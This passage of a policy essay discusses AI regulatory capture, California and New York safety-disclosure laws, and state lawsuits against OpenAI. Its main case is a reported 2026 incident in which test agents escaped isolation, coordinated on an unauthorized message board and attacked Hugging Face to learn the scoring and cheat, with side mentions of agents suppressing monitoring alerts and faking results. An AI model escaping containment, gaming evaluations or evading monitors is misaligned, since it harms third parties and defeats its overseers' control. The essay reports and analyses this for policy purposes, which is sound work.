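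*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists several features of AI that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, companies that know far more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few firms. Recruiting from those firms helps regulators narrow the knowledge gap but gives the firms another way to influence regulation.

Former lab staff may also share their old employers' ideas about which dangers matter. Even if nobody lobbied them, they could be very strict about bioweapons, which the labs worry about, and pay less attention to surveillance or fraud. An earlier EU expert group on AI shows how membership can shape an agenda. According to von Knebel, only four of its 52 members were ethicists, and its guidelines dropped proposed prohibitions on some uses of AI, including autonomous weapons.

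Borrowing experts can also leave an agency as dependent on companies as before. If the experts take their knowledge with them after a year or two, the institute has to ask the companies for replacements. It could reduce this problem by having the experts train permanent staff and write down their methods, and by recruiting more people like Davies, who learned the work without first joining a lab.

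An institute could bar staff who used to work for a developer from evaluating that company's models, at least for a few years, and still have them work on other companies' models. Because there are so few developers, this would sometimes exclude the person who knows a model best. That person could still explain to colleagues how the model works, while someone else decides how serious its faults are.

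Nobody has compared how AI testers treat their past or future employers with how they treat other developers, as Tabakovic and Wollmann did for patent examiners. There are far fewer advanced AI models than patent applications, but each model goes through many tests. A safety institute could make the comparison possible by recording who ran each test, what they found, how serious they judged it to be, and where they worked before and afterwards.

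## State attorneys general against AI developers: the first lawsuits

The British and American safety institutes can examine a model only if its developer agrees. A state attorney general can demand a company's documents or sue it without its consent, and several used those powers against AI developers in 2026. California's suit against OpenAI, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on November 16, is the case closest to a safety inspector's work. It concerns how the company tested models it had not released.

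### Disclosure laws in California and New York

Two states have passed laws on the safety of the most advanced models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's similar RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Both laws require large developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks, and neither requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

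| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Deadline for reporting a serious incident** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| **Who can sue for it** | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| **Specialist office** | None; the Office of Emergency Services collects reports | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

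A lawyer can enforce such laws without much engineering knowledge. SB 53 lets the attorney general sue a developer for breaking its own published plan, so she can compare what the company promised with what it did, without deciding whether the plan was good enough. But a company that promises little is less likely to break its plan, and judging whether a plan is too weak takes the kind of expertise an inspectorate has.

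SB 53 also defines a reportable incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside tests meant to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company might therefore not have to report an attack in which its model stole data but hurt nobody.

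Federal politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That November, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress opposing a similar provision in the annual defense bill (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). Congress left the provision out. In December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal a state law, but the threat of a court challenge gives attorneys general a reason to rely on older laws that apply to every business.

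### Suing under general laws

The title of Bonta's complaint names two of those older laws, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Because it covers any unlawful practice, the state can use it against companies that break other statutes. The public-nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares, such as the right to use a public road or breathe clean air.

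Courts disagree about what nuisance law covers. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for homes decades earlier, when they knew it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the sale of lawful products. Neither case involved something a company was still testing, so OpenAI can argue that nuisance law doesn't apply.

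Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, more than five months before California did. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that ChatGPT harms children and other users, and that OpenAI knew of the danger. The complaint contains ten claims, including negligence and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). Florida can call users and parents as witnesses, which makes its case easier to investigate than one about events inside a laboratory.

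Florida also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, from The Innovation Attorney, explains that Florida law allows this for executives who directed or knowingly permitted deceptive practices. If Florida wins on that point, its case could deter individual managers more than the BP cases did, because shareholders bore nearly all of BP's punishment.

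### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack software. The tests used agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction. OpenAI gave the models weaker safeguards than its public products have, to learn what the models could do and what protections they would need. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and, in most cases, apart from one another.

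The agents got around both restrictions. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later studied transcripts of the agents' work. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

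Some of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could cheat. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

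Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out about the attack. The company writes that its monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and that it connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and then notified Hugging Face. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. On either account, the agents attacked another company for more than two days before anyone at OpenAI understood what was happening.

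### California's claims

California Attorney General Bonta alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He argues that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively, tested them in an environment with known weaknesses, and missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by giving assurances that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. His nuisance claim is that the testing endangers anyone whose computer is connected to the internet.

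Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to end these practices, give up any profits from them and refund money it obtained improperly. He is also seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

The penalty could be trivial or very large, depending on how the judge counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counted once against each defendant, the total would be $400,000. But a judge may count misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of more than 200,000 violations.

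An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the money. A judge could require stronger isolation or appoint an outside monitor, as in the BP case, but would first have to decide what counts as safe testing.

OpenAI told reporters that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has found. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the company's statement that it has published detailed findings, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. The complaint about being singled out has some merit, since METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied users, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But other companies' incidents don't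 rebut the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its own safeguards.

### The 80 incidents

Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. If both figures are right, the state's investigation uncovered more than 50 incidents that the public hadn't known about.

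It is hard to tell how serious the incidents were, because an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website and a swarm that broke into another company might both count as a loss of control. In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI's figure doesn't show how bad each incident was, but Bonta's wording encourages readers to imagine 79 others like the Hugging Face attack.

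The state says it couldn't find out more because OpenAI "thwarted" its investigation. Bonta had announced the investigation in September. He served a subpoena on September 30, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). He alleges that OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

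A subpoena has limited power in practice because the company's lawyers can dispute what it covers and redact what they hand over, and a state that objects has to go to a judge. The state sued seven weeks after issuing the subpoena, which moved that dispute into a court that can order OpenAI to produce documents and make its engineers testify.

### Where the technical facts come from

Bonta's lawyers got much of their evidence from OpenAI, the company they are suing. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the report that the company had missed several warnings. In its shorter public account, OpenAI writes that in late May one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The people who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the board or understand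 its significance.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also cited OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. He cited research OpenAI published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable.

The METR and Redwood investigation was more independent, but OpenAI set its limits. The three researchers worked on the company's premises for a total of six days and took no payment. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. It could remove non-public information from their report, though they wrote that, apart from the removals they noted, it had cut nothing important to their conclusions. Their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes and the agents' later break-in to the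 company's own systems. Their report is therefore strong evidence of what the agents did but weak evidence of what OpenAI's managers knew.

The managers' knowledge is central to the lawsuit because Bonta alleges that OpenAI acted knowingly. In OpenAI's account, staff members each saw part of the problem but didn't put it together. That could be negligence, but it differs from deciding to run a test that everyone understood to be unsafe. E-mails and testimony from before July could settle the question, but the state apparently didn't have them when it sued.

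| Claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI's account; transcripts studied by Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI admits it |
| OpenAI staff saw early signs of trouble | OpenAI's account | OpenAI admits it, but says incident leaders didn't grasp them |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | The state's description of what OpenAI told it | Alleged |
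| OpenAI knowingly ran dangerous tests without adequate safeguards | The state's reading of the evidence | Alleged |
| OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards | The state's comparison of OpenAI's statements with events | Alleged |
| OpenAI withheld information from investigators | The state's description of OpenAI's replies | Alleged; OpenAI says it cooperated |

No court has ruled on any of these claims.

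### Independent but selective

California had no AI inspectorate when the attack happened, so Bonta's suit is a better test of what a litigator can do alone than of whether one can correct a lenient regulator. It still supports part of the case for outside litigators, since his office made the dispute public and obtained a figure that OpenAI had not published.

Lawyers in an attorney general's office also depend less on AI companies for their next job. New Jersey's former attorney general, Matthew Platkin, now represents a woman suing OpenAI over an alleged mental health crisis, according to NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*. A reputation for pursuing technology companies is useful in that kind of work. Other government lawyers will go on to defend such companies, but that prospect generally did not seem to make SEC lawyers gentler in court.

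Elected officials, by contrast, have an incentive to bring cases that voters will notice. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced the suit under a title written for headlines. Bonta sued the company whose failure had been in the news since July, whereas an inspectorate could check every large developer's testing environment. If other developers conclude that OpenAI was punished mainly for being noticed, they may put more effort into avoiding attention than into containing their agents.

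### Timing and expertise

Bonta sued about four months after the attack, roughly half the time the federal government took to sue BP. The attack caused limited harm, whereas most of the earlier court cases followed deaths. The nuisance claim is about future danger, so a judge could order changes before anything worse happens.

But a final ruling may come too late to affect the models the case is about. If the case moved at the same pace as the one against BP, a decision against OpenAI would come in the summer of 2030, long after the company had replaced the models it was testing in 2026. A temporary order could come much sooner if the state convinced a judge that it was likely to win.

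The shortage of engineers is a more basic problem. California's complaint lists eight lawyers besides Bonta, while the British institute has more than 100 technical staff. The state can hire experts, as the government did against BP. The website The Criterion AI reports that Bonta is also building AI expertise in his own office, but it gives few details. Many suitable experts will have worked for AI companies or will want to, so the revolving door could affect the state's witnesses as well as an inspectorate's staff.

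Independent evaluators such as METR could be an alternative, but they work in the labs by invitation, and companies might stop inviting them if their researchers regularly testified against developers. METR has asked for outside investigators to get broad access after serious incidents, including the ability to run the models involved. A law guaranteeing that access would let evaluators help a court without depending on the defendant's goodwill.

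An earlier letter to OpenAI shows what can go wrong without technical advice. On August 3, 15 attorneys general, including those of Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, wrote to Altman, relying on press reports and the companies' public statements. In the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), they described the attack as an attempt to steal an answer key, but Wijk and colleagues later found that this was not the main motive. They also asked OpenAI to stop all tests of advanced hacking until it could show that it could run them safely. A pause might have been sensible, but a long one would have left OpenAI knowing less about what its models could do. An inspectorate with good engineers could have told the company which test environments to fix and let the rest continue.

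### Whether lawsuits discourage disclosure

OpenAI had described its mistakes in detail, and the state used the description against it. Companies that see their own reports quoted in a complaint may publish less in future.

The best way to stop companies from keeping quiet to avoid lawsuits is to make the reports compulsory. If a company has to report an incident within 15 days or 72 hours, silence is itself a violation. The 80 alleged incidents also suggest that voluntary disclosure was incomplete before anyone sued. Compulsory reporting would help more if California's definition covered serious escapes that injure nobody.

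Whistleblowers are another source of information. Tips from insiders started the main investigations at MMS. Bonta quotes in the complaint a warning from current and former OpenAI employees about a catastrophic loss of control. The 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI not to retaliate against staff who report wrongdoing. SB 53 gives some employees legal protection, but engineers whose wealth is in company shares may hesitate to come forward.

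An inspectorate's files would be more useful than either. If inspectors had visited OpenAI in June and warned in writing that agents were reaching the internet, Bonta could have compared the warning with the company's response. New York's new office could keep such records if it gets the staff and access to inspect the labs. An office that only collected companies' own reports would add little.

### Lobbying attorneys general

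Companies try to influence attorneys general too, and OpenAI had dealt with Bonta long before he sued it. In September 2025 he said he was "encouraged" by a conversation with Altman about children's safety, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). His office was then deciding whether to oppose OpenAI's plan to restructure its business, which had grown out of a charity.

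Bonta let the plan go ahead that October. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists the concessions he won after a year and a half of investigation and negotiation, including promises that OpenAI would prioritize safety and stay in California. The promise to stay benefits the state's economy but not safety, which suggests that an attorney general, like a state bank examiner, may give weight to local business.

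In Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), an alliance of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups asked Bonta to reconsider the deal, arguing that it did not adequately protect the charity's mission. Their criticism doesn't show that OpenAI had captured his office, and a captured official would be very unlikely to have sued the company 13 months later. Still, Bonta had negotiated over safety for more than a year without preventing the testing failures he now alleges.

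In April 2026 OpenAI also asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate a rival, Elon Musk, for allegedly anticompetitive efforts to block its restructuring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). Companies are entitled to report wrongdoing by competitors, but an attorney general who relies on such tips may end up investigating whichever company has the most powerful enemies.

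The number of states makes it harder for a company to protect itself by winning over one official. Forty-two attorneys general opened a joint investigation of OpenAI in June 2026 and subpoenaed it about advertising, data and the treatment of minors, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). The 15 who wrote in August were all Republicans, while California's Bonta is a Democrat. But states can also make conflicting demands. OpenAI could satisfy California by making its hacking tests safer, but the 15 states had asked it to stop the tests until it could prove they were safe.
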